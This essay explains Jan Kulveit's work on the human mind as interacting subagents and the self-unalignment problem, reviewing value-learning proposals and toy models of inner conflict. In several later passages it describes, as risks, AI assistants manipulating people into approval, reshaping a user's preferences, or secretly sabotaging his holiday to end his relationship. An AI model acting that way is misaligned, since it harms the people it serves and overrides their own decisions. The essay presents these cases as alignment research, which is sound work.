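# Jan Kulveit's earlier writing on predictive minds and self-unalignment, and how it led to hierarchical agency

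## Value learning, predictive minds and agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit is a researcher in Prague who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He co-founded and leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which started at Charles University in 2022, and was previously a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He argues that his field lacks a formal theory of hierarchical agency, his term for agents having other agents as parts. A company is a typical example, because both the firm and the people who work in it pursue aims.

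Kulveit set the idea out at length in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which built on two earlier texts. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) sketches the human mind as a set of interacting subagents, or agents within a larger agent. *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that people are not aligned with themselves under most definitions of alignment. Both texts criticise an assumption common in value learning, and the 2018 text draws on a theory of the brain to do so.

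### Learning what people want

Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from their behaviour, answers or approval, so that nobody has to specify it in full, which tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

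The AI usually has to infer a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. One can then describe a consistent person as choosing the option with the highest expected number. If Anna ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 reproduce her ranking. If she also ranks water above tea, no numbers can, because tea's number would have to be both larger and smaller than water's. The essay series *Value Learning* calls the attempt to give an AI the correct utility function "ambitious value learning". One essay in the series, *What is ambitious value learning?*, asks whether the attempt could succeed even with unlimited computing power and data.

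In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject the usual "preferentist" view of alignment. Its theses include that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent, and that an AI aligned with a single person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still finds this view dominant, including in the now standard training of language models on people's ratings of their answers, and objects that such training treats preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a simple utility function hides how people derive some of their values from other values. It argues that an AI could use these connections to work out values it has never seen anyone act on.

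In 2018, Kulveit criticised the view that the human mind is a unified whole that roughly optimises a utility function ranking states of the world. He thought this was a poor model of people and not the best way to think about AI either. In discussing it, he repeatedly referred to five proposals.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's actions and looks for the reward function (another name for a utility function) that those actions were maximising. It assumes that the person acted optimally, or nearly so. Many reward functions usually fit the same record, so the algorithm needs a further rule for picking one.

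Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose cooperative IRL (CIRL) as an alternative. It treats the human and the robot as two players in a game who receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, written as a parameter θ. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn it.

Their example is a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human considers only her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that started with every θ equally likely and treats her choice as an expert demonstration can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8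 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.04 on her own turn but shown the robot that she barely prefers one to the other. It would then have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

All of this assumes that the human has a θ, the parameters of a reward function, to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make θ static and let the human observe it directly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the requirement that the human act rationally, but still assumes the human knows the parameters of one reward function. Someone whose wants conflict may have no single reward function to teach.

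In approval-based training, the AI estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if she thought it over, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This requires only the overseer's ratings, not her utility function, but the quality of the AI's decisions is largely limited by how well she can judge them.

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is an attempt to raise that ceiling. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI and combines the answers (amplification). The next AI then learns to imitate the whole team (distillation), and the cycle repeats. The goal is implicit in how the human combines the answers, so nobody writes it down. Christiano and colleagues tested the method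 on five toy algorithmic tasks with a hand-coded program in the human's place, so their good results don't show what happens to a real person's judgement over many rounds.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people it wishes to be, wherever those idealised wishes agree. These wishes can differ from what people currently say and do. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in Yudkowsky's sense.

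Yudkowsky did take inner conflict into account. He wrote that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection", used the term "muddle" for self-contradictory wants, and required the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. But he had no procedure for getting from Fred's brain to Fred's idealised wishes, a step he called "something complicated".

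### How a prediction becomes a goal

The 2018 text is based on predictive processing, a theory that the brain runs a model of the world which constantly predicts its sensory input, down to how active each photoreceptor should be. Most information flows from this model towards the senses, and what travels back is mainly prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. If a laptop screen looks the way its owner expects, for example, little needs to be sent back. An older view in cognitive science has information flowing mainly in the other direction, from the eye inwards, layer by layer, into more and more abstract representations.

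Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, extends this to action. In a 2024 interview, Daniel Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explained it with a cup of tea. Suppose a man believes that in a few seconds he will be holding the cup. He sees and feels that his hand is empty, which produces a prediction error. If he could only perceive, he would have to drop the belief, but because he can also act, he can keep it and make it true. His brain solves the same kind of problem as in perception, working out where his muscles are most likely to be if he is holding the cup a moment from now. Higher layers supply a rough position for the arm, lower layers fill in how far each muscle fibre should contract, and the remaining errors guide the hand until it has the cup. For example, if a muscle is contracted to 0.6 and the prediction is 0.75, it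 removes the error by contracting further.

Filan objected that the man could also get rid of the visual error by looking at a photograph of his own hand holding the cup. Kulveit replied that a static picture would not fit the man's model of the world, but that a good enough fake does fool people. In the rubber-hand experiments, an assistant strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden real hand at the same time, and the subject starts to treat the rubber hand as his own. Kulveit accepted that eyes and muscles must differ somewhere, and placed the difference at the outer boundary of the system, where a muscle can carry out a prediction and a photoreceptor cannot.

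One quantity, the variational free energy, covers both ways of removing error:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world (where the cup is, how warm the body is) and o is the observation that reaches the senses. The system's current belief, q(s), assigns a probability to each possible state. Its model of the world, p(o,s), gives the probability that state s and observation o occur together. ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is the average over all states, weighted by q.

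Because p(o,s) = p(s|o)p(o), F splits into two parts. The first measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o), the best possible belief given the observation, and perception reduces it by revising q. The second is −ln p(o), which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Revising q doesn't change this part, but action can reduce it by bringing about an observation that is more probable under the model.

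Nothing in the scheme so far would make an animal eat. Kulveit told Filan that such a system, left to itself, would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The standard remedy is the fixed prior, a prediction that evidence cannot revise. For example, suppose a brain has a prior of 37 °C for body temperature and its sensors report 35.5 °C, an error of 1.5 °C. If the prior and the sensors both have a standard deviation of 1 °C, then F, leaving out a constant, is half the sum of the squared gap between sensor and belief and the squared gap between belief and 37 °C. With an ordinary prior, which evidence can revise, the belief settles halfway, at 36.25 °C, and F falls to (0.75² + 0.75²)/2, or about 0.56. The brain concludes that the body is running cold but does nothing to warm it.

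With a fixed prior, the belief stays at 37 °C. The error remains 1.5 °C, and F remains 1.5²/2, or about 1.13, until the reading changes. Shivering or putting on a jacket raises the reading, which reduces F to 0.125 at 36.5 °C and to zero at 37 °C. The prediction of 37 °C therefore works as a goal.

Kulveit guesses that evolution had to fix only a few variables, which older control circuits already regulated through chemicals in the blood. DNA holds too little information to specify a goal such as a career, and he thinks most human goals, unlike a target body temperature, come from learning. For example, someone who has learned that he normally wears a jacket at 10 °C will predict that he will wear one when he goes out, and so he picks one up. After enough years he also expects the city to have shops that sell jackets, and would be unhappy to find none.

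### What is in dispute

Kulveit considers predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists as an account of perception, and active inference more disputed. In the comments under *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, he put his own confidence at 0.95 for predictive processing and 0.6 for active inference, which he favoured largely for its theoretical beauty. He put only 0.1 on Friston's account of motivation being complete.

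An even more sceptical commenter there pointed out that active inference comes in many versions, and that at least one reproduces expected-utility planning exactly and so gives no reason to think that people lack a utility function. Later formal work supports this. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) give an agent one probability model for what will follow from its actions and another for what it prefers. The logarithms of the probabilities in the second model serve as utilities. They argue that any reward-seeking algorithm that meets their assumptions can in theory be rewritten in this form.

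The commenter also objected that people seek out novelty, which a creature trying to avoid surprise should not do. This objection is weaker against Da Costa and colleagues, whose agents favour actions that they expect to provide information about the world. The commenter suggested an experiment that would give better evidence, because the theories predict different behaviour. An animal would receive falsely discouraging feedback on a task, and the experimenter would then suddenly correct the feedback. An animal minimising prediction error might first return to where it had believed it was, while one pursuing the reward should carry on from where it is. The commenter listed several confounders, and nobody in the thread reported running the experiment.

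Kulveit's case against the single utility function therefore needs two ingredients besides active inference. The first is several fixed priors that conflict with each other, and the second is bounded rationality, which means reasoning with limited time, computation and information. A mind without these limits could in principle combine all its targets into one consistent ranking, but a brain has to save energy. Kulveit was surer of bounded rationality than of any other ingredient. He gave a 0.99 probability that it is important and traced most human biases to it.

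### Parts that count as agents

If a mind has several targets that it cannot revise, one can describe the machinery around each as a small agent with its own aim. Kulveit made this connection in a comment under the 2022 announcement of his group, where he wrote that the "agenty subparts" in his 2018 text are basically what Friston calls fixed priors.

The general idea is much older. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the mind as a crowd of simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Kulveit found these agents often too simple, closer to logic gates than to anything with a motive. The subpersonalities that some psychologists describe seemed to him too complex, because they are almost complete people, and explaining a human as a group of humans doesn't help an alignment researcher much. He wanted parts of intermediate complexity within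 a predictive brain, and in 2018 he knew of no literature that described them.

Kulveit borrows a test for what counts as an agent from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a system from the laws of physics (the physical stance), from the function it was designed to serve (the design stance), or by attributing beliefs and desires to it (the intentional stance). He calls a system an agent when the intentional description is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the same cat would be enormously long.

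Agency on this test is a matter of degree. "It wants 37 °C" is a short description of a shivering reflex, but a description of the circuit would not be much longer, so describing the reflex as wanting something saves little. The test also works at any scale. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit agrees that a corporation passes it, while a random crowd is easier to predict by modelling the people in it. When a corporation and its employees both pass, he calls the corporation a superagent and the employees its subagents. He does not yet have a satisfactory answer to what turns a collection of agents into a superagent, so for now he considers whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent.

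## 2018: the human mind as interacting subagents

Kulveit presented the model of the mind in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* as a best guess. He warned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience and might have made basic mistakes, and he trusted the research questions at the end of the text more than the details of the model. Even if the model was wrong, he expected that a utility function would not naturally describe human motivation. As of May 2026, he still recommended the text on his profile page, with the note "old but still mostly holds".

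### How the parts arise and compete

In the model, evolution inserts goal-directed parts into the brain's hierarchy of predictive models. Each part acts to keep its own variable at a desirable value, much as the fixed prior for body temperature does. Some of these variables, such as hunger, are simple, but others, such as social status, seem to take a lot of computation to track.

The parts sit among the layers of the hierarchy and respond to abstract variables that other layers compute, so they have no direct contact with the world. For example, a part that tracks status responds to an estimate of how colleagues regard the person. Kulveit thought each part might well optimise its own utility function. Because the parts share one body, they can get in each other's way, and he supposed that some have enough computing power to model competing parts in a basic way.

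Emotions connect this machinery to the body. When someone recognises a lion, the body releases chemicals, the brain senses the change, and the higher layers combine that sensation with other information into a state of fear. Kulveit guessed that genes use such bodily responses to feed a reward signal into the system. Only a tiny part of the computation is conscious, and much of the conscious self's work is dealing with other people and justifying the person's behaviour to them.

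Kulveit added the goal-directed parts because he doubted that Friston's theory fully explained where goals come from. He gave his own multi-agent hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and active inference 0.6, so he must have thought that a mind could have such parts even if active inference were false.

Kulveit's evidence for subagents came from psychotherapy, meditation and cases where people seem to "defect against themselves". The first two rely heavily on introspection, which is weak evidence here because, by his own account, people are conscious of little of what their brains compute. When a reader asked for a version with measurable inputs and outputs, he replied that fitting the whole model to human data did not seem feasible yet.

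### Beliefs that act like motives

In this model, a motive can affect behaviour only through layers of predictions that are full of beliefs, so motives and beliefs are hard to separate. Kulveit gives the example of a person who strongly predicts failure and suffering and may then act in ways that bring them about. If a student stops studying because she is certain she will fail an exam, and then fails, an AI that assumes she acts nearly optimally would infer that she wanted to fail, or at least didn't mind.

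Kulveit thought the boldest prediction he could draw from active inference was that people have a general bias towards acting to prove their models right, even when this harms them. The sceptical commenter agreed that the bias exists but thought it arose because social animals benefit from being seen to be right. He therefore wanted to run his false-feedback experiment on animals that don't live in groups.

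Beliefs and motives are hard to separate even if the brain doesn't work by prediction. *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's 2019 survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values, describes Stuart Armstrong's proof that nobody can infer anything about what someone wants from behaviour alone. A man who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or he may like coffee and choose as badly as possible. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle it either, so a learner needs some assumption that goes beyond the behaviour. Armstrong suggested treating regret as a sign of what people really wanted. This would help with a student who is sorry that she failed but, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, not with someone who regrets every choice. Armstrong's proof shows only that the problem is possible in principle, and Kulveit's model adds a reason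 to expect it in ordinary people.

Kulveit also doubted that one can always extend a person's values to situations that the person's models don't cover. For example, a man's wishes about his own survival rest on a model in which there is only one of him. If a machine could copy him, there might be no fact about which copy he wants to survive.

### A whole that has no natural utility function

The second problem Kulveit raised was that a utility function may suit the parts of a mind better than the whole. He illustrated this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

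Suppose one part of Eva's mind wants to finish her thesis and another wants to rest. A part cooperates by leaving the other its share of the evening, and defects by continuing to pull at her attention. Each part scores higher by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). In a single round both parts therefore defect, and Eva spends the evening half writing and half watching television. Each part gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

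An AI that used inverse reinforcement learning would see a woman repeatedly choosing such evenings. It would infer that she likes them and might help her have more, although both parts of her mind would do better if she wrote first and rested afterwards.

When the game repeats, the parts can also settle into cooperation, with each prepared to defect for good if the other defects once. Let δ be the weight a part gives to the next evening relative to tonight. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to it, while defecting tonight and getting 1 ever after is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is stable if δ is at least 0.5, but permanent defection is stable too. Eva could therefore switch from one pattern to the other even if her parts' goals stay the same.

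Kulveit wrote that a sequence of such outcomes does not in general maximise any utility function. Taken literally, this is too strong, because for any single sequence, Eva maximises the function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. But one can write this function only after the fact, and it doesn't predict what she would do in a new situation.

There may still be no simple, stable utility function that both predicts Eva's choices and reflects what her parts want. Both parts prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so any function that respects their shared preference must rank cooperation higher, yet Eva ends up with mutual defection. Kulveit comes close to this weaker claim elsewhere in the text when he says that a utility function does not "naturally" represent the results of such interactions.

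He accepted that people sometimes come close to maximising utility, either when one part is in control, as in many narrow tasks, or when the parts reach a bargain, which may not last. He expected the worst inconsistencies where very different parts are involved, which was his answer to the objection that treating people as unified agents is good enough in practice. People trade shares for money fairly consistently, but many trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates on different occasions. Someone who pays €30 on Saturday to save an hour, and on Monday works an extra hour for €10, has lost €20 and gained no time.

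Some evidence from neuroscience favours a more unified picture of the mind. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found more than a dozen studies indicating that two regions of the primate brain encode the value of different goods on a common scale. This is a problem for the view that the mind has no common measure of value, but less so for Kulveit, who allowed that the parts could agree on a joint valuation at one moment and on a different one later.

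### Learning from the part that talks

Many alignment proposals deal only with the conscious part of the mind, which narrates and justifies. Kulveit called it the "rider", after a metaphor in which the rest of the mind is an elephant. If the rider is mostly occupied with social rules, an AI that learns from it may learn a society's norms but miss much of what people value.

An AI can observe a norm correctly and still misjudge what people value. In December 2018, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about "silly rules" such as dress codes. People punish those who break a dress code, so an AI could conclude that they care about clothes as much as about property. In the paper's model, belonging to a group is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders would punish someone who broke an important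 rule. Harmless rules like dress codes give members more chances to learn whether bystanders do punish. People may therefore have good reason to enforce a dress code without caring about the clothes.

Kulveit also argued that many preferences are mostly preferences for fitting in with others, based on simulations of what those others want. He imagined five people who interact closely. Suppose one proposes a Thai restaurant because she expects the other four to like it. Her choice reveals more about her picture of them than about her own taste, and their tastes may in turn depend on their pictures of her. An AI that watches only her has to work backwards through several layers of simulation. Kulveit suggested that observing all five could be easier, because the AI could learn what people have in common and what is particular to each.

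### Four meanings of alignment

If a mind has parts, it is no longer clear what an AI should be aligned with. Kulveit distinguished four possibilities.

An AI can align with the mind's outputs without asking the person questions, as in approval-based training. Only the result of the conflict among subagents then counts. If that conflict leaves the person unable to approve or disapprove, the AI observes the lack of a response without learning that a conflict caused it.

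Alternatively, the AI can align with the outputs and also query the person, as in CIRL. The choice of question can then determine which part of the person answers. In an example of Armstrong's, which Turchin and Denkenberger repeat, a man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year he will want to live until the next. If the AI asks about his whole life, he will say he wants it to end by a hundred, but if it asks on each birthday, he will always say he wants another year. Kulveit warned that asking questions gives the AI a lot of power to manipulate. He added that not asking offers little protection in practice, because an AI that receives feedback on its actions can choose an action to provoke a response from a particular part.

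The AI can also align with the whole system, including the process that combines the parts. Kulveit's example was a large neural network trained on a lot of human data to predict what a person would want or approve of.

Finally, one can define an AI as aligned if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the human. This indirect definition leaves much of the work of understanding H to the AI.

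Kulveit found iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) the most interesting case to test against these meanings. He thought IDA could probably pass any property on to more powerful systems, as long as each round preserves it. Approval is conceptually the easiest property to pass on, but the result could be a superhuman system that is very good at manipulating people into approving.

If IDA carries forward a model of the whole person, the model may become detailed enough to be a mind that can suffer, and running it could then be a crime against that mind. The model could also stop resembling the person, because the balance between its parts may shift as it becomes more powerful.

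Under the indirect definition, Kulveit imagined that the AI might end up aligned with one part of the mind in a self-consistent way. Suppose Eva's AI serves the ambitious part of her, and that part wants it to continue. This arrangement is stable, but an AI that served the part that wants rest could be equally stable, and which one she gets might depend on where the process started. Such an AI would also need some internal representation of what Eva wants, which brings back the problems of modelling the whole person. Kulveit also didn't see how anyone could establish that a system had this kind of alignment.

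### What happens when the parts gain computing power

The danger for IDA leads to Kulveit's most distinctive research question. He asked what happens to a system of subagents when it has more computation available. He saw no reason to expect the subagents to keep their relative power, since one that tracks status can probably use far more computation than one that tracks hunger.

Suppose Eva's two parts divide ten free hours in proportion to their computing power. With equal power, each gets five hours. If a more capable model of Eva gives her ambition nine times as much power as her wish for rest, ambition gets nine hours and rest gets one. An AI acting on that model would overwork her, although neither part has changed its aim.

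Kulveit noted that the outcome may change even if all parts gain power at the same rate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if both parts learn to look further ahead and δ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, cooperation becomes possible. This would help Eva, but parts that are better at planning might also be better at exploiting each other.

Kulveit thought that if someone learned a person's system of motivations and then put that system under pressure to behave consistently, it might become more internally aligned, possibly because one part takes control and "wipes out the opposition". The resulting system could be perfectly consistent but still represent the person poorly.

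He also called for work on inverse game theory, inferring the players' objectives from how they interact. This is harder than inferring one agent's goal, since two players who always defect may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma or may both like that outcome best. Another question he raised was how a brain with limited energy decides which details of the world to leave out of its models. On the non-technical side, he suggested helping people become more self-aligned, since aligning an AI with self-aligned people seemed safer.

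David Manheim, who was writing a paper on multi-agent systems, commented that the technical questions were too vague to work on. Kulveit replied that he could expand each of them and that work on some had begun, but he preferred to try them out before publishing more.

### Whether the argument needs a predictive brain

The sceptical commenter agreed with most of Kulveit's conclusions but thought that predictive processing did little to support them. One can argue, without any theory of the brain, that a group of agents doesn't behave like a single agent. Even standard decision theory has trouble separating beliefs from values, because in one version different combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences. Kulveit replied that this ambiguity is much more limited than what he had in mind and leaves the structure of the decision intact.

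The commenter also questioned whether cognitive limits always make a person's preferences harder to infer. In some models of bounded rationality, the more a person values an option, the more often she chooses it. Her mistakes are then informative, because picking tea seven times in ten indicates a milder preference than picking it every time.

Kulveit replied by explaining the construction again, from layers that only model the world to fixed priors that interact. He believed the commenter had misunderstood it, and that the rest made no sense without it. But he conceded that some of the research questions, including the one about parts gaining power at different rates, make sense without active inference.

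That concession matters because extending predictive processing beyond perception is still disputed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, calls the extension "probably a wrong turn". If he is right, Kulveit loses his explanation of where the parts come from and his particular reason for expecting people to fulfil their own bad predictions. The argument about Eva's evenings is unaffected, since it assumes only that the mind has parts with conflicting aims.

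Shah raised a different objection in the Alignment Newsletter. He agreed that working out a human utility function and then optimising it was unlikely to succeed, but he preferred a less precise model, such as one giant neural network, to a more detailed model of interacting subagents, because a model that assumes less can be wrong in fewer ways. This probably means giving up on a formal definition of "values", which he thought acceptable, since IDA doesn't use one either. His approach avoids having to identify the parts of a mind correctly, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's question about scaling. A network that imitates a conflicted person well may reproduce the conflict, and nobody would know how the balance shifts as the network grows.

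### Whether the parts are agents

When Kulveit published his longer account of hierarchical agency in 2024, a commenter objected that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. The commenter wrote that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that although one can describe a mind that way, the description is not very useful.

In a later online discussion, a participant with about two decades in computational cognitive neuroscience gave a fuller version of this view. He held that many goals compete in parallel, but that complex planning needs a tightly connected set of higher brain areas that can handle only one plan at a time, so a person is one agent that switches between goals. A craving can influence the planner through learned associations without doing any planning itself. Another participant, who also thought that goals mostly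 take turns, quoted an example from someone who was trying to save money but felt tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, so as not to notice that it would cost money. A single planner that wants pizza at that moment is enough to produce such haste. Others were not convinced. One pointed to self-deception about status, which looks like one goal working against another outside a person's awareness. Another described conflicting drives over whether to go to bed.

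The neuroscientific objection counts against Kulveit's stronger claim that some parts model and outmanoeuvre their rivals, but it doesn't rule out conflict between a person's goals. Someone who plans for pizza at one moment and for saving money at the next still has no single stable utility function for an AI to learn, even if the same planner makes both plans.

Shard theory, which several alignment researchers were developing in 2022, offers another way to think about parts without sharp boundaries. One of them explained it in the comments under the announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, using the example of a three-layer neural network trained with rewards for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each reward changes only one layer, the layer that learns to help never comes to value maths, and the network's behaviour is a compromise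 between layers with different values. Real training is much less tidy, so the values spread over overlapping regions of the network. Shard theorists call the denser regions "shards".

Kulveit saw shards as basically his own "agenty subparts". He treats agency as a matter of degree, so he too expected fluid boundaries. He disagreed with the shard theorist's description of human values as a failure of inner alignment, in which a trained system ends up with goals other than those its training was meant to instil. He thought evolution had produced a workable way to signal to a complex brain which states are valuable, through a channel that can carry little information.

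The shard theorist also concluded that being misaligned with oneself is not unique to humans. He expected any sophisticated system trained by reinforcement learning to develop conflicting values and to need ways of negotiating between them. If he is right, an AI built to serve a conflicted person may have similar conflicts of its own.

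## 2022 to 2023: what it means to align an AI with a person in conflict

In his 2018 text, Kulveit reached the problem of inner conflict through a theory of the brain, but the problem doesn't depend on one. When he and his colleagues announced the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in June 2022, they described a person simply as a system whose parts want different things. *The self-unalignment problem* developed this description in April 2023. Its framing and ideas are mostly Kulveit's, and Rose Hadshar did most of the writing.

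Kulveit and Hadshar treat alignment as a relation, f, between an AI (A) and its principal (H), the person, group or organisation whose wishes the AI should follow. Each alignment proposal implies its own version of f. One can then use H in place of A and ask whether H is aligned with itself. Relations that everything has to itself, such as "is as tall as" but not "is a parent of", are called reflexive.

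Whether people pass this test depends on what f means. If f means "does whatever H's decision process produces", everyone passes, because people do what their own decision process produces. So Kulveit and Hadshar go too far when they claim that people fail whatever a proposal means by alignment. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that people fail or may fail under most definitions. If f means "does only what H would approve of on reflection", anyone who has stayed up too late and regretted it fails. If f means "never passes up an outcome that all of H's parts prefer", Eva fails whenever both parts of her mind defect.

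Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the problem with a toy model from the 2022 announcement. H has parts p₁ to pₙ, which want different things but share a model of the world. An aggregation mechanism, Σ, which could be a vote, a bargain or a struggle, turns their wants into one action. In 2018 the parts came from fixed priors, but here they can come from anywhere, and Kulveit and Hadshar add that describing them as agents is not always useful.

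### One evening, three answers

In this model, "what H wants" could mean what Σ produces, what the individual parts want, or what a Pareto-optimal mechanism would produce. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one part without being worse for another.

Kulveit and Hadshar give no numbers, but an invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Marek has a free evening. One part of him wants to get ahead at work, another wants company, and a third mainly wants to get away from his desk. The parts score his three options as follows:

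| Option | Ambition | Company | Away from desk | Highest score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Dinner with friends | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Gym | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

If the loudest part wins, Marek works. If he picks the option with the highest sum, he goes to dinner. If he picks the one with the highest product, he goes to the gym, which is the Nash bargaining solution if each part gets zero when they fail to agree. Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the choice, because switching from any option to another makes at least one part worse off.

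The answers also depend on units. Multiplying all of one part's scores by the same number doesn't change what that part prefers, but it can change which option wins. Multiplying the company scores by 1.25 raises that part's score for dinner to 11.25, and the loudest-part rule switches from work to dinner. Halving them instead lowers the sum for dinner to 8.5, and work wins with 11. The loudest-part and sum rules therefore need a unit that all the parts share. The product rule doesn't, because rescaling one part multiplies every product by the same factor, but it does need a zero point for each part. Pareto optimality needs only each part's ranking.

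An AI that serves Marek has to use a rule like this, even if nobody chose it. Kulveit and Hadshar find three approaches implicit in existing proposals. These approaches roughly regroup the four meanings of alignment from 2018.

### Following the decision

The AI can align with the output of Σ, such as Marek's instructions or approval. People combine their wants imperfectly, so this systematically neglects some parts of them. If Marek's desire to work is the strongest and always wins, the AI will help him work every evening.

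The output of Σ also depends on how someone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when the experimenters gave its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical.

Kulveit and Hadshar worry more that a capable AI, once it had worked out the parts and Σ from the outputs, could get more approval by changing the person. They imagine someone who asks an assistant to make him more productive at work. Friends, family, sports and art also take up his attention, so the assistant could make him more productive by making him stop caring about them. It may understand that he doesn't "really" want this and do it anyway, because it is aligned with his request.

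A commenter proposed a simpler rule, that the AI should do what people say and avoid damage. Kulveit replied that doing what people say is roughly the same as aligning with the output of Σ, and that a strict ban on damage can mean doing nothing, since almost every action carries some risk.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show formally how both problems arise. They give a person a different reward function for each state of mind and let the AI's actions change that state. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it has a reason to change Bob if the interaction lasts at least three steps,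 even though nobody has told it to.

They compare eight objectives, and all have flaws. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will keep him one. Their most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every possible version of Bob would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing, which in this example rules out acting at all.

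Micah Carroll commented under the 2023 essay that this work formalises some ways in which people are not self-aligned. But it deals with versions of a person at different times, while the toy model has parts that disagree at the same moment. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics of the Bob example fits a different story in which the influence seems good. For example, a reluctant student may come to love a subject that a tutor pressed on him. Likewise, a formal theory of agents and their parts could presumably describe how an AI changes a person without settling whether the change is legitimate.

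In the 2022 announcement, Kulveit and his colleagues also warned that, under some definitions of alignment, an AI that seems successfully aligned would gain from making its principal more self-aligned, whatever else it was trying to do. For example, if Marek's wish for company faded, he would complain less about his assistant's plans. They thought this pressure on people could be dangerous and that few researchers had studied it.

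Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, so designers need to govern how such systems influence what people want. They divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They want a person's values to develop coherently, but coherence alone would favour an assistant that talked Marek out of his friendships. Their other conditions have to rule this out. These include that the person endorses the changes on reflection and is protected against manipulation.

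### Serving the parts

Alternatively, the AI can learn what each part of the person wants and combine those wants better than the person does. It might replace a crude internal vote with a bargain among the parts, or make every change that benefits some parts and harms none.

This can conflict with the person's own way of deciding. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a man asks an assistant to choose a holiday destination for him and his partner. The assistant simulates years of the man's inner dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid of living alone, and that he would leave if he thought about it long enough. So it books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. Even if the assistant is right about every part of him, it has overruled the way he makes up his mind.

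A commenter on *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* had been more optimistic in 2018. The commenter wrote that if the mind is a collection of agents with their own utility functions, aligning with it is "not too hard", as long as one can find a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. This would simplify the problem, because bargaining theorists have studied fair division for decades.

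But fair division needs a list of the parties, and a mind has no predefined list. Suppose a psychologist describes Marek's ambition as two parts, one that wants status and one that wants money, each with the scores ambition had before. The sum for work rises to 21, against 16 for the gym and 13 for dinner, so the highest-sum rule now picks work instead of dinner, even though Marek hasn't changed. The product rule still picks the gym here, but splitting a part can change its choice in other cases because the rule counts that part twice.

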